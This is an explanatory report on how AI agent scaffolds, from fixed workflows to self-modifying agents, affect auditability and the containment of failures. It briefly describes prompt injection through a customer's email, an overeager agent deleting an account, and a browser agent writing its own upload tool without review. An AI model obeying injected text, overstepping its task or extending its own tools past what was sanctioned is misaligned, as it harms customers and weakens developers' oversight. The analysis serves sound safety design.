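# Constrained Scaffolding and Open-Ended AI Agents: What Each Does for Safety

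## What a scaffold fixes and what it leaves to the model

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other programs. Companies use agents to write and repair code, answer customers, search records and file expenses. A language model on its own can only turn text into text, so an agent also needs software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it proposes and stops it when the budget runs out. Engineers call this software the scaffold or, increasingly, the harness.

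Developers differ over how much a scaffold should fix in advance. Some write every step in code and call the model only at set points. Others follow the common advice to loosen the scaffold and let the model choose its own steps using a general-purpose command line. In a growing body of research, agents can also rewrite parts of the scaffold itself. The choice affects safety because people supervise agents largely through the scaffold, which contains the permissions, approval steps and logs.

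### Model, scaffold and tool

Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the widest definition of a harness, which is every piece of code, configuration and execution logic that isn't the model. This includes the prompts, the tools and their descriptions, the file system the agent works in, the rules that block certain commands, and the logs. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools and environment separately. Here, "scaffold" means everything in Osmani's definition, including permissions and memory.

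A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a web search, a database query or a refund. The developer gives the model the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes, but not the code behind it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model, scaffold and tools interact in OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a programmer asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the current permissions, the list of tools and the programmer's request, and sends it to the model. The model can answer with a message, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, such as a request to run the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can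 repeat hundreds of times before the model sends a closing message.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. At every turn of the loop, ordinary software can therefore log the request, hold it for a person or refuse it before anything runs. Most oversight of agents depends on this step, including automated review, in which a second model approves or blocks a proposed action.

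The scaffold can't always inspect an action before it runs. Some tools, including web search and code execution, can run on the model provider's servers, and Anthropic notes that execution has usually finished by the time the developer's application is notified. A single shell command can also start a program that takes a thousand actions, none of which comes back through the loop for inspection. The trace, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, tool calls and results, may then contain only one line for all thousand.

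### Workflows and agents

People used the word "agent" loosely for years. Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. He was welcoming Anthropic's December 2024 guide of the same name, which drew a distinction that much later writing follows. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" orchestrate the models and tools, while in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. This report uses the same distinction between fixed workflows, where code written in advance sets the order of steps and the model fills in each one, and open-ended agents, where the model chooses its own next step, usually with access to a shell or a code interpreter.

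The guide advised developers to look for the simplest solution that works and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. For many applications, a single well-prepared model call is enough. Workflows suit well-defined tasks where predictability matters, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound.

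Even in that guide, the distinction between workflows and agents is hard to maintain. In routing, one of its workflow patterns, a model sorts incoming messages, such as refund requests, and sends each to a separate process. In another, orchestrator-workers, a central model comes up with the subtasks while working, so it already decides much of their order. An appendix also describes customer support, including refunds, as a natural fit for agents. Either a workflow or an agent can handle a refund, which suggests that the two categories are too coarse.

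### Three decisions

Control over a scaffold can be split into three parts: setting the order of steps, setting the list of tools, and being able to change the scaffold's own code. Either the developer or the model can hold each part.

Anthropic's distinction is based on what decides the order of steps. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and sorted them by what controls the loop. In one, Aider, the user picks the files and runs the searches, and the model has no tools to call. In two, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the scaffold sets the sequence. In nine, the model chooses which tools to use and how to explore. The last, Prometheus, is a hybrid in which the model chooses freely within each stage and the scaffold controls the move from one stage to the next.

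A developer can keep a tool registry, which is a list of approved tools with rules on who may call each one and within what limits, and still let the model call them in any order. Or the developer can supply a shell and, in Osmani's phrase, let the agent "build the tools it needs on the fly". A tool that the agent codes itself, whether for one task or for reuse, is a self-written tool. The number of tools on the list is a poor guide to how much it restricts the agent. Among Rombaut's 13 agents, Moatless Tools defines 37 kinds of action, while mini-swe-agent's only tool is a shell, so its list is the shortest non-empty one in the study but also among the least restrictive.

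Changing the scaffold's own code goes deeper. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods by which coding agents learn from their own work, separate updates to "assets", such as tools and memory, from updates to "architecture", the code and configuration that govern execution. A new tool adds an operation. An architectural change alters when the agent validates its work, say, or whether a reviewer has to see an intermediate result. A very small edit of that sort can affect many later decisions, so the survey treats the scope of a change as more informative than its size in code. As changes go deeper, they also become harder to attribute and to reverse. A self-modifying agent is one that can change the scaffold that will run its later tasks. The agent that merely saves a new tool stands at the shallow end of this, since later tasks inherit the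 tool but the loop and the permission rules stay as the developer left them. (Retraining the model's weights is deeper still, and lies outside the scaffold.)

| Design | Who sets the order of steps | Who sets the tools | Who can change the scaffold's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Free-choosing agent with a tool registry | Model | Developer | Developer |
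| Open-ended agent that writes its own tools | Model | Model, within its permissions | Developer |
| Self-modifying agent | Model | Model | Model, with or without human review |

A model's capability does not determine how much a scaffold leaves to it. Developers can put a very capable model in a very rigid workflow, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a property they can design independently of capability.

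*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on a single scale, from a model whose output has no effect on the program's course, through models that pick a branch, a tool or the next step, up to a model that creates and executes new code. The scale is useful, but it combines decisions that can be divided between the developer and the model. For example, a fixed workflow might include a step in which the model writes a database query and runs it against a read-only copy. This system reaches the top level because the model creates and executes code, even though the developer set the order of steps and the limits. The paper's text is more precise than its scale, since it reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints".

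Real systems mix the designs. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 coding agents combine several control structures. For example, AutoCodeRover's code fixes the order of its stages, but the model picks among eight read-only tools within the search stage. Liu (2026) reports in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* that companies increasingly build workflows that use agents at particular points and let those agents choose their own steps.

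A model can also write the workflow itself. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that lets the model write a custom harness for the task at hand. According to Anthropic's product documentation, the harness is a script that a separate runtime executes and that the user can read and rerun. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives the scale as tens to hundreds of subagents, which are further copies of the agent working in parallel. As in any workflow, code fixes the order of steps while the script runs, but the model wrote that code a few minutes earlier, and it can run without anyone having read it.

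### One duplicate charge, three designs

In a hypothetical case, a customer of a software company writes that her card shows two $40 charges on the same day for one monthly subscription, and she asks for a refund of one.

In the fixed workflow, the model reads her message and labels it "duplicate charge". Code then fetches the payments on her account and looks for two with the same amount, card and date. If it finds them, and the sum is under $100, code issues the refund and the model drafts a polite reply. Otherwise, code sends the case to a member of staff. The model cannot issue a refund, whatever the message contains. If the customer had accidentally signed up twice, under two email addresses, her account would show only one charge, the comparison would fail, and she would have to wait for a member of staff.

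With a tool registry, the agent can call a handful of approved tools in any order: search customers, list payments, refund a payment up to $100, send a reply, and pass to staff. If it finds only one charge, it might search by the customer's name, find the other account, and refund the payment there. It can't refund $400, because the limit is set in the tool's rules, which the model can't change.

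Commercial products already work like this. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway outside the agent's code that intercepts each tool request and checks it against written policies. The worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let only a user named John call a refund tool, and only for $500 or less. The system denies every request that no policy permits, and a single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. A person has to compare the example's stated requirement with its code to notice that they differ. The requirement is "$500 or less", but the code tests for an amount below 500, so it doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500.

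In the loosest version, the agent has a shell, access to the payment records and a credential for issuing refunds. It writes a short script that finds pairs of payments with the same amount, card and date, runs it on this customer, refunds one payment of the pair, and saves the script for the next complaint. Over time it may build up a useful collection of scripts. But if another customer deliberately bought two licences on one day, the saved script would treat the second payment as a duplicate. A developer's coded comparison could contain the same mistake; the difference is who, if anyone, examined the rule before it was used to issue refunds. If the agent also edits the scaffold to send every message about a double charge directly to its script, it has become a self-modifying agent.

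### Three tests

A system is auditable if a reviewer can establish what happened and why. For the $40 refund, the reviewer must first establish which payment the system returned, on whose authority and by which code. The reason for the refund is harder to establish. In the fixed workflow, it is a condition that anyone can read. Where the model chose the step, the reviewer has the trace and whatever explanation the model gave. Where a saved script made the choice, the reviewer needs the version that ran that day.

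Failure containment is about how far a mistake can spread. An engineering post by Anthropic divides the risk of a deployed agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and containment concerns the second. The usual term for the most harm an agent could do with the access it has is blast radius. The capped tool limits the harm to $100 per call, so the total depends on how many calls the rules allow. The script can do whatever harm the credential permits, unless something else limits it, such as a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary on the files, network and processes the agent's code can reach.

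The failure may come from a plain error, an overeager action or prompt injection. An overeager action is a harmful or unauthorised step that an agent takes while trying to complete the user's task, as when the support agent deletes the customer's second account so that it can never charge her again. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a line in a customer's email telling the agent to refund the whole year.

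Capability covers how many such complaints the system settles correctly, how much it costs to run, and how many complaints it leaves for staff. A design that fails the customer with two accounts is less capable, even though no error appears in any log.

A system can do well on one test and badly on another. One that issues ten thousand wrong refunds and records each of them perfectly is auditable but very poorly contained. A locked-down agent might do no damage but also resolve nothing.

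Writers on agents also disagree about what happens to oversight as the model makes more of the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that each increase in autonomy cedes more human control and raises the risks to people. Liu argues that governance shifts from the pipeline the developer designed, in a workflow, to the conditions under which the model may act, in a free-choosing agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice* takes a view close to Liu's, treating the model, harness, tools and environment each as a potential point of oversight, though Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that view being true.

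In the refund case, the fixed workflow requires an engineer to read one comparison before launch. The registry requires someone to set the refund limit and someone to look at the traces afterwards. The saved script requires somebody to know that it exists. These examples leave open whether moving decisions from the developer to the model weakens oversight or only changes where it has to happen.

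## The case for fixed workflows

Engineers who favour fixed workflows want to do most of their supervision before the system runs. When they know the steps in advance, they can test each one separately, check that the steps fit together, and make a named person responsible for each. If an agent chooses its own steps, they can't do this in advance, so they have to supervise it while it runs or read its trace afterwards.

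### What known steps make possible

In the refund workflow described earlier, an engineer can write a hundred customer messages, run the labelling step on them and count the wrong labels. The step that compares payments is ordinary code, so she can test it on two charges to one card, two charges to different cards, and a charge of exactly $100. The workflow has only two endings, a refund or a referral to staff, and she can test every route to both. If she gave the same hundred messages to the agent with a shell, it might settle all of them, but the next message could still lead it to a series of actions nobody has seen before. Nobody can be certain how the model in the labelling step will label a new message either, but a wrong label can only send the message to one of a few known places.

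Engineers can also find mistakes in the order of steps without trying them on real cases. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written procedure into explicit steps, each with a list of the information it reads and produces. The compiler checks whether each step will have the information it needs on every route. If a clinic's procedure retrieves the medical record only for high-risk patients, but a later step needs the record for everyone, the compiler flags the mismatch before any patient reaches that step. In another check, models work through invented cases using both the original text and the compiled steps, and the compiler compares the results. This exposed a workflow that checked whether a referral existed but not whether it came from someone entitled to make one.

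Fixed workflows make responsibility easier to assign because businesses already divide work into steps. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes company workflows as built from approval rules, validation checks and separation of duties. Separation of duties means, for example, that one employee can't both order goods and approve the payment. If a step in the software matches a step in the existing process, the manager who owned the old step can own the new one.

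*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which describes a system for assigning customs codes to goods, summarises the practitioners' view that a workflow offers "lower variance, easier debugging, and tighter cost control" when the stages of a task are stable and known in advance.

### What deployed teams chose

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked teams how they had built their working systems. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and six with pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main analysis on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

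Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model works on its own within each task, so this is a workflow with small agents inside it. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. These figures measure how long a system runs unattended, not who chooses the steps, so an open-ended agent that stopped for approval after every command would also count among the 68%.

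The teams said they restricted autonomy to keep their systems controllable and to let human experts catch errors. Many were adapting an existing business process. They attributed the step limits to the complexity of the problems, the unpredictability of the model's plans and the time that long runs take. Reliability was their biggest development problem, and they dealt with it partly by limiting what agents could affect. Six teams gave agents read-only access, and three ran them in sandboxes or simulated environments. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability in return for control.

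The study is good evidence of what these teams chose and why, but it can't show that the choice made their systems reliable. The researchers recruited participants starting from their own professional network, and companies could decline to take part. The interviews covered only projects that had reached users, and abandoned projects may have used fixed workflows just as often. The data are also old for this field. The interviewed teams reported using Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o3, and developers have since released much stronger models. Some teams may have loosened their workflows in response. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

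Evidence from 2026 suggests that companies still restrict agents closely. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. In production, seven companies used only assistants, four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review, and one ran a workflow with several agents. None let agents build complete software from a general request. Four companies were experimenting with more ambitious systems than they used in production. One participant explained that in safety-related work, people must know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they can use it daily. The sample is small, and the researchers chose participants for their relevant experience. Still, *From Assistance to Agency* (2026), a review of agents in software delivery, similarly found that agents have limited authority inside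 processes that people govern.

Surveys of intentions give less steady results. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, a majority of respondents (56%) said they already let some changes reach production on automated evaluation alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a fast fall may be due as much to who answered as to any change of policy.

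In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) looked at banks, utilities and manufacturers, and warned that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for electrical grid planning, and engineers make the decisions. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica's rule is to limit what agents can do, but not necessarily how they reason. A tool registry would satisfy this rule without fixing the order of steps. The late-2026 evidence therefore supports limiting agents' authority and having people make the decisions more than it supports fixed sequences.

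### Turning an agent's route into a procedure

Developers often don't know the right steps when they start. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking in which an agent finds these steps. The system handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month, and each recurring kind of incident can pass through four stages.

In the first stage, discovery, an incident that matches no existing procedure goes to an agent. The agent can investigate freely within a set scope, but it needs human approval before it changes anything. The system records the full trace.

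After the system verifies that the repair worked, software captures the procedure by extracting the ordered list of tool calls from the trace and the conditions the agent used to choose between branches. It replaces details such as device names and times with parameters, and marks the points where a person gave approval. The result is a template for the next incident of that kind.

The third stage turns the template into a hybrid procedure. By default this requires at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs, and no recent case of a person overruling the agent. The procedure must also pass tests that the system generates from earlier successful traces. From then on the steps are fixed, and the model only interprets, classifies or summarises at set points.

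In the last stage, ordinary code replaces the remaining model calls. The hybrid procedure must first succeed at least 50 times, with the model's classifications at least 99% consistent. The new rules must cover every variation in the inputs seen so far, all the tests must pass without the model, and a person must review the logic.

Malik gives these figures for the three kinds of execution. Tokens are the pieces of text that providers count to measure how much a model is used.

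| Execution | What the model decides | Reproducibility | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-orchestrated | Which steps to take, within a set scope | About 50% | 10,000–50,000 |
| Hybrid | How to interpret or classify, at set points | About 90% | 1,000–5,000 |
| Deterministic | Nothing | 100% | 0 |

The system can also return a procedure to an earlier form. A firmware update once changed the format of a command's output, and a deterministic procedure could no longer parse it. The system returned the procedure to its hybrid form so that the model could interpret the new format, then promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

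Malik found that over eight months the share of deterministic runs rose from zero to about 45%, leaving roughly 30% hybrid and 25% led by an agent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. As Malik acknowledges, these are observations of one platform without a controlled comparison, so cheaper models or a different mix of incidents could account for some of the saving.

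The reproducibility figures have a weaker basis. They appear in the definitions of the three kinds of execution, and the production evaluation doesn't report measuring them. The 100% figure follows from the design, since the same code given the same input does the same thing, even when the code is wrong.

Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because engineers can check deterministic logic before it runs but can catch an agent's mistakes only as they happen. Malik reports that in production the platform resolves over 90% of common categories of incident without human help and makes unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers. Malik's *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an earlier account of the system, gives much the same figures. Neither paper separates the figures for fixed procedures from those for the agent,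 so readers can't tell whether the fixed procedures make fewer mistakes than the agent did.

Promotion also replaces a safeguard, because a person approves each change the agent makes but reviews the code of a deterministic procedure only once. If the reviewer misses a mistake, the procedure will repeat it on every matching incident until failed runs, safety violations or failed tests trigger a demotion. A wrong repair that runs without errors might cause none of these.

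### How fixed workflows fail

The oldest complaint about fixed workflows is that they handle only the cases their developers foresaw. Ordinary business processes contain many cases that developers don't foresee. Pal and Bhattacharya analysed 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. The average case took about six recorded events, but the longest took 990. They described each situation in detail, including the type of item and the sum involved, and counted how often each combination of situation and next step appeared in the whole log. About one decision in eight involved a combination that appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about one in sixty involved a combination that appeared fewer than 50 times.

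Defenders of workflows reply that code can pass unfamiliar cases to a person or an agent, as Malik's system does. This works if the code can detect an unfamiliar case. The firmware update was easy to detect because it stopped the procedure from running, but the customer who bought two licences on one day is harder to detect because the workflow would refund her without raising an error.

A second complaint is that workflows become tied to one model. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, scaffolds and tests came to depend on how a particular model behaved, and that a newer model could break them. One team kept old models running beside new ones for this reason. The best reply comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave six models the same medical procedure, first as text and then as compiled steps. Success rates ranged from 28% to 60% with the text and from 72% to 88% with the compiled steps.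 The models all passed or all failed on 80% of cases with the compiled steps, against 48% with the text. Making the steps explicit therefore made the results depend less on which model was used, at least for this procedure, and a step written entirely in code doesn't depend on a model at all.

Workflows also have faults, and some of these undermine the argument from testing because each step can pass its own test while the whole workflow fails. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, studied 307 failures in ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users assemble workflows from visual blocks. Blocks that call a model caused over half of the failures, and blocks that control the logic came second. In 32% of failures, the cause was in a different block from the one where the problem appeared; for logic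 blocks the figure was 45%. In one example, a travel assistant lost the user's time limit when it divided up the task, and the user noticed only on seeing the finished itinerary.

Knowing where a fault lies makes it much easier to repair. Ma and colleagues built an automated repair system that fixed only 16.3% of failures when given neither the location nor the cause, and its changes broke 13.9% of the cases that had previously worked. When given both, it fixed 66.8% and broke 2.8%. Faults in the structure of a workflow, such as badly ordered dependencies, were generally harder to repair than faults inside a single block.

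*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026) offers a broader classification. It sorts 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from public discussions and code changes in 229 GitHub repositories into 65 types in 16 families. Each family belongs to one of three categories. A failure is "agentic" if the agent's own behaviour caused it, "non-agentic" if outside conditions did, and "mixed" if both contributed. For example, a failed tool call is agentic if the agent supplied a wrong value, but non-agentic if the request was valid and the service was down.

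On GitHub, 51.7% of the failures were agentic, 47.5% non-agentic and 0.8% mixed. Most often, an external tool or interface failed (26.3%), followed by the agent misusing a tool (14.9%). More than three-quarters of the failures arose during execution, after the system had interpreted the goal and made a plan.

These proportions complicate the case for fixed workflows. Fixing the order of steps takes planning away from the model, but only 0.7% of the GitHub failures were planning failures, compared with 8.1% of the failures in research papers. A service outage stops a fixed workflow just as it stops an open-ended agent. But developers may report crashes more readily than poor plans, which often leave no error message. Li and colleagues warn that their percentages don't measure how often failures happen in use. Their GitHub data end in August 2025. Their definition of an agentic workflow includes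 systems that plan for themselves, so the results aren't specific to fixed workflows.

### Fixed steps or easier tasks

Developers tend to fix the steps when a task is predictable, and predictable tasks are easier for any system. Deployed workflows could therefore be reliable because their tasks are easier, not because their steps are fixed. Malik's system selects explicitly, using promotion rules that pick out procedures the agent was already performing well.

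A small experiment in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) shows that an easy task can be a misleading test of fixed workflows. Dhage ran two small open models on two invented tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. Each combination of model and task ran 100 times. Without fixed steps, the agents were right in at least 97% of runs. Requiring a set sequence, with one tool per step, made the runs more alike in one combination, less alike in two, and had no clear effect in the fourth. Dhage traced the variation to the wording of the plans that the models wrote before starting. When software required each plan to follow a standard format, and recorded the standard version instead of the model's own words, 98% to 100% of runs matched. Much of that improvement came from the change in what the system recorded, since the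 agents had already been using the same tools in the same order.

The evidence from harder tasks is also mixed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that succeeded on fewer than a third of attempts and found that giving them a fixed plan did not consistently make them more reliable. However, a plan that a model is supposed to follow constrains it less than a sequence enforced by code.

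The experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to separating the two explanations. It held the tasks and models constant, so easier tasks can't explain the differences in its results. Across 488 cases from 11 kinds of work, three models averaged about 56% success when they followed the written procedure and 84% with the compiled steps. On the medical procedure, the compiled steps gave the right result in all ten repeated runs for about 72% of cases, compared with 16% for the written procedure.

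But the compiler also gave each step less material to read, which may have helped as much as the fixed order did. The tests rewarded following a known procedure, and the researchers chose models cheap enough for routine use, so a stronger model might gain less. On warehouse inspections, one model did worse with the compiled steps, succeeding in 50% of cases compared with 80% with the written instructions. Above all, the tests compared the compiled steps with a model following written instructions, not with an agent free to work out its own procedure.

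Malik's platform could provide the missing comparison between fixed procedures and the agent on the same kinds of incidents. It could send a random share of the incidents that match a deterministic procedure back to the agent, with the same tools and permissions, and researchers could compare how often each method made a wrong repair. If the agent did as well, the reliability would come from the kinds of incidents involved, and the fixed procedure would mainly be saving money. Fewer wrong repairs under the procedure would show that the fixed steps themselves improve reliability.

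The trial should include incidents that look familiar but have an unfamiliar cause, since a fixed procedure is likely to do worst on these. Researchers could also sort the cases by predictability beforehand, as Pal and Bhattacharya did for purchasing. They measured how often each situation in past records was followed by its most common next step. On later purchases, that frequency was within 3.4 percentage points, on average, of a simple simulated agent's accuracy. If fixed steps still had an advantage in the least predictable cases, easy tasks could not be the reason for that advantage.

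## The case for loose scaffolds and self-written tools

Engineers who favour loose scaffolds doubt that developers can predict what a model will need. They would rather give it a few general tools, such as a shell and a text editor, and let it work out the steps and write any other tools it needs during the task. Their main reason is that models improve quickly, so a scaffold built around the weaknesses of one model may limit the next one.

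### From chess programs to agents

The advice traces back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Chess researchers had spent years encoding what they understood about the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Kasparov. General methods also won in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because adding human knowledge always helps at first, which encourages researchers to keep doing it, but later holds progress back.

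Sutton was writing about how researchers build AI systems, but others have applied his argument to the software around a finished model. Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, quotes the researcher Hyung Won Chung, who advised adding the structure that today's computing power requires and removing it later, before it becomes the bottleneck. Chung was talking about model design, but Lee applies his advice to scaffolds.

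The slogan "start with maximal capability, then restrict" comes from *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, a January 2026 post by Zunic, a co-founder of Browser Use, whose software lets agents operate web browsers. Zunic thinks agents fail because developers left out an action the agents needed, not because the models are weak. Zunic therefore wants developers to let the model do almost anything a person could do in a browser before adding safety measures and other constraints. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) more cautiously suggests that developers regularly ask what they can stop doing for the model.

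Sutton's essay supports this advice less than the borrowed name suggests. The general methods Sutton had in mind are search and learning. Deleting a helper function is neither, although it leaves more of the work to a model that learned its skills from data. The essay is also about the long run, and a company that has to ship a product this month may reasonably keep helper functions for their short-term benefit.

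### The argument in steps

The argument for removing parts of a scaffold runs roughly as follows:

1. Each part of a scaffold makes up for something the model can't do by itself.
2. Models improve, and in time they can do it.
3. The part then limits the model, and developers still have to maintain it.
4. Developers should therefore remove it.

There is good evidence that models outgrow parts of their scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up jobs early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in at once, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold clear the text and pass notes to a fresh copy of the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets had become "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

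But better models don't make every part of a scaffold unnecessary at once. An engineer at Anthropic built a scaffold in which one agent expands a short request into a specification, another writes the application and a third tests it. When the engineer cut the scaffold back radically, performance fell, and it was hard to tell which missing part had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the rule that divided the work into short sprints. But without the planning agent, the system built applications with fewer features. The testing agent also still found real gaps, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off but captured no sound.

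These are one engineer's judgements of particular builds, so they support the method more than they support keeping any given part. The engineer concluded that as models improve, the useful additions change but don't run out. Old parts can also come back. One example is compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and carries on. Bowne-Anderson, who teaches engineers to build agents, recounts that handoffs between agents replaced it, and that it returned as models became more capable.

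Maintaining old parts takes work. Browser Use's earlier software had separate code to catch each of several kinds of Chrome crash, and its developers had to keep all of it compatible with Chrome's internals. Bowne-Anderson reports that the agent company Manus redesigned its system five times in a year.

Traversal's *The Bitter Lesson for Agent Harnesses* describes one part that limits the model, a router that sends each software failure to a specialist agent. If a faulty release looked like a database problem and showed up only as an odd pattern in the metrics, the router would choose the wrong specialist before any model had examined the evidence. Traversal sells agents that investigate such failures, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Its objection applies mainly to routes that developers guess in advance, not to steps drawn from an agent's successful runs, as on Malik's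 platform.

### Parts that help and parts that restrain

The argument's first step is wrong, because only some parts of a scaffold make up for a weakness in the model. A planning agent, a context reset and a ready-made function for clicking buttons all help the model with its task. Other parts restrain the model by limiting what it may do, making it wait for permission, or recording its actions for someone else to check.

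One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the part would still have a purpose if the model did the task perfectly. A context reset would not, but the $100 limit in the refund case would, because the company has decided that only staff may refund more than that, however accurately the model reads complaints.

The bitter-lesson argument is about ability, so it supports removing the parts of a scaffold that help the model once the model no longer needs them. It gives no reason to remove restraints, which are mostly about authority, outside attackers and the need to check.

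Careful advocates already accept this. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* urges developers to strip the scaffold down, but it also advises them to keep dedicated tools for some actions that need a security boundary, and suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. Bowne-Anderson expects many scaffold features to expire but lists guardrails, traces and handoffs to people among the fundamentals that will remain. In an assistant built by the health company Maven Clinic, for example, the application supplies the member's user ID instead of asking the model for it, which removes one way for the model to fetch the wrong person's records. Zunic's January post is less careful. It criticises planning modules and output parsers, which are helping parts, and then says that models "don't need your guardrails", which could mean either kind of part.

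A defender of the broader argument could answer that restraints also contain assumptions about the model. The coding company Amp once had an experimental mode in which its agent planned without editing files. According to Bowne-Anderson, Amp dropped the mode once models reliably obeyed a plain instruction to plan and not edit. The point is fair for restraints that guard only against the model's own mistakes. But evidence of obedience, not skill, justified the change, and a model can become more skilled without becoming more obedient. An unwanted edit is also usually easier to undo than a refund.

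Greater ability can even make a restraint more necessary. If an agent's code runs on the same machine as its credentials, a prompt injection can get the agent to read them. Developers often try to reduce this danger by limiting what each credential permits. Anthropic points out in *Scaling Managed Agents* that this assumes the model can't do much with a limited credential, an assumption that weakens as models get smarter. Anthropic therefore put the credentials where the agent's code can't reach them. Like Zunic, it was responding to an outdated assumption about what the model can't do, but its reasoning led to a tighter restraint.

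Many parts of a scaffold both help the model and restrain it, so deleting them is risky. A call to a dedicated refund tool, for example, reaches the scaffold with named inputs, such as the payment and the sum, so software can check, block or log it. A shell command arrives as a string of text, whatever the action. A strong model may not need the refund tool, since it can write the request itself. But if the developer deletes the tool, the check on the sum goes too, unless the developer moves it elsewhere, such as to the payment service.

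### The upload function nobody wrote

In April 2026, Browser Use released a harness that takes this argument nearly as far as it can go. Zunic's *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* describes it as about 600 lines in four files. One file contains instructions for the agent, a 13-line file runs the Python code the agent writes, and a third keeps a connection to Chrome open. The fourth, `helpers.py`, began with 192 lines of short functions for common actions, and the agent may edit it. These functions send commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), a low-level interface that lets other software control the browser.

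The developers had forgotten to include a function for uploading files. When the agent reached a web form that required a file, it searched `helpers.py` and found no suitable function. It wrote `upload_file()` around an existing Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) command, which brought `helpers.py` to 199 lines, and uploaded the file. When a later 12-megabyte upload exceeded the limit of about 10 megabytes, the agent read the error and switched to sending the file in pieces. Nobody had told it to repair its own tools. The developers discovered the new function when they read the git diff, a line-by-line record of changes to the code.

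The episode shows that a model can fill a small gap in its tools without waiting for a developer. The gap was easy to fill because the command already existed and the agent needed only seven lines to use it. Zunic gives no failure rate, but offered a Mac Mini to the first person to find a task the harness can't do, apart from captchas and two-factor logins. In October 2026, Browser Use's *Browser Harness* (2026) reported that the harness fully solved 11 of 100 test tasks. Its average score was about the same as those of three rivals with predefined tools, though it used fewer tokens.

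The function's seven lines were easy to review and preserved in the diff, but the developers read them only after the upload. From the diff, they could see how the function worked, but not which files the agent had sent or where. An agent limited to a fixed list of tools would have stopped at the form, and someone would have had to decide whether it should be able to upload files at all.

The agent also had no way to know why the function was missing. These developers had forgotten it, but others might leave it out on purpose to stop an agent that reads private documents from sending them anywhere, and the file would look the same. Leaving out a tool restrains an agent only if it has no other way to do the same thing, and this agent could already upload files by sending CDP commands directly. Writing `upload_file()` only made this more convenient, so a reviewer would have been wrong to treat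 `helpers.py` as a complete list of what the agent could do, even before the edit.

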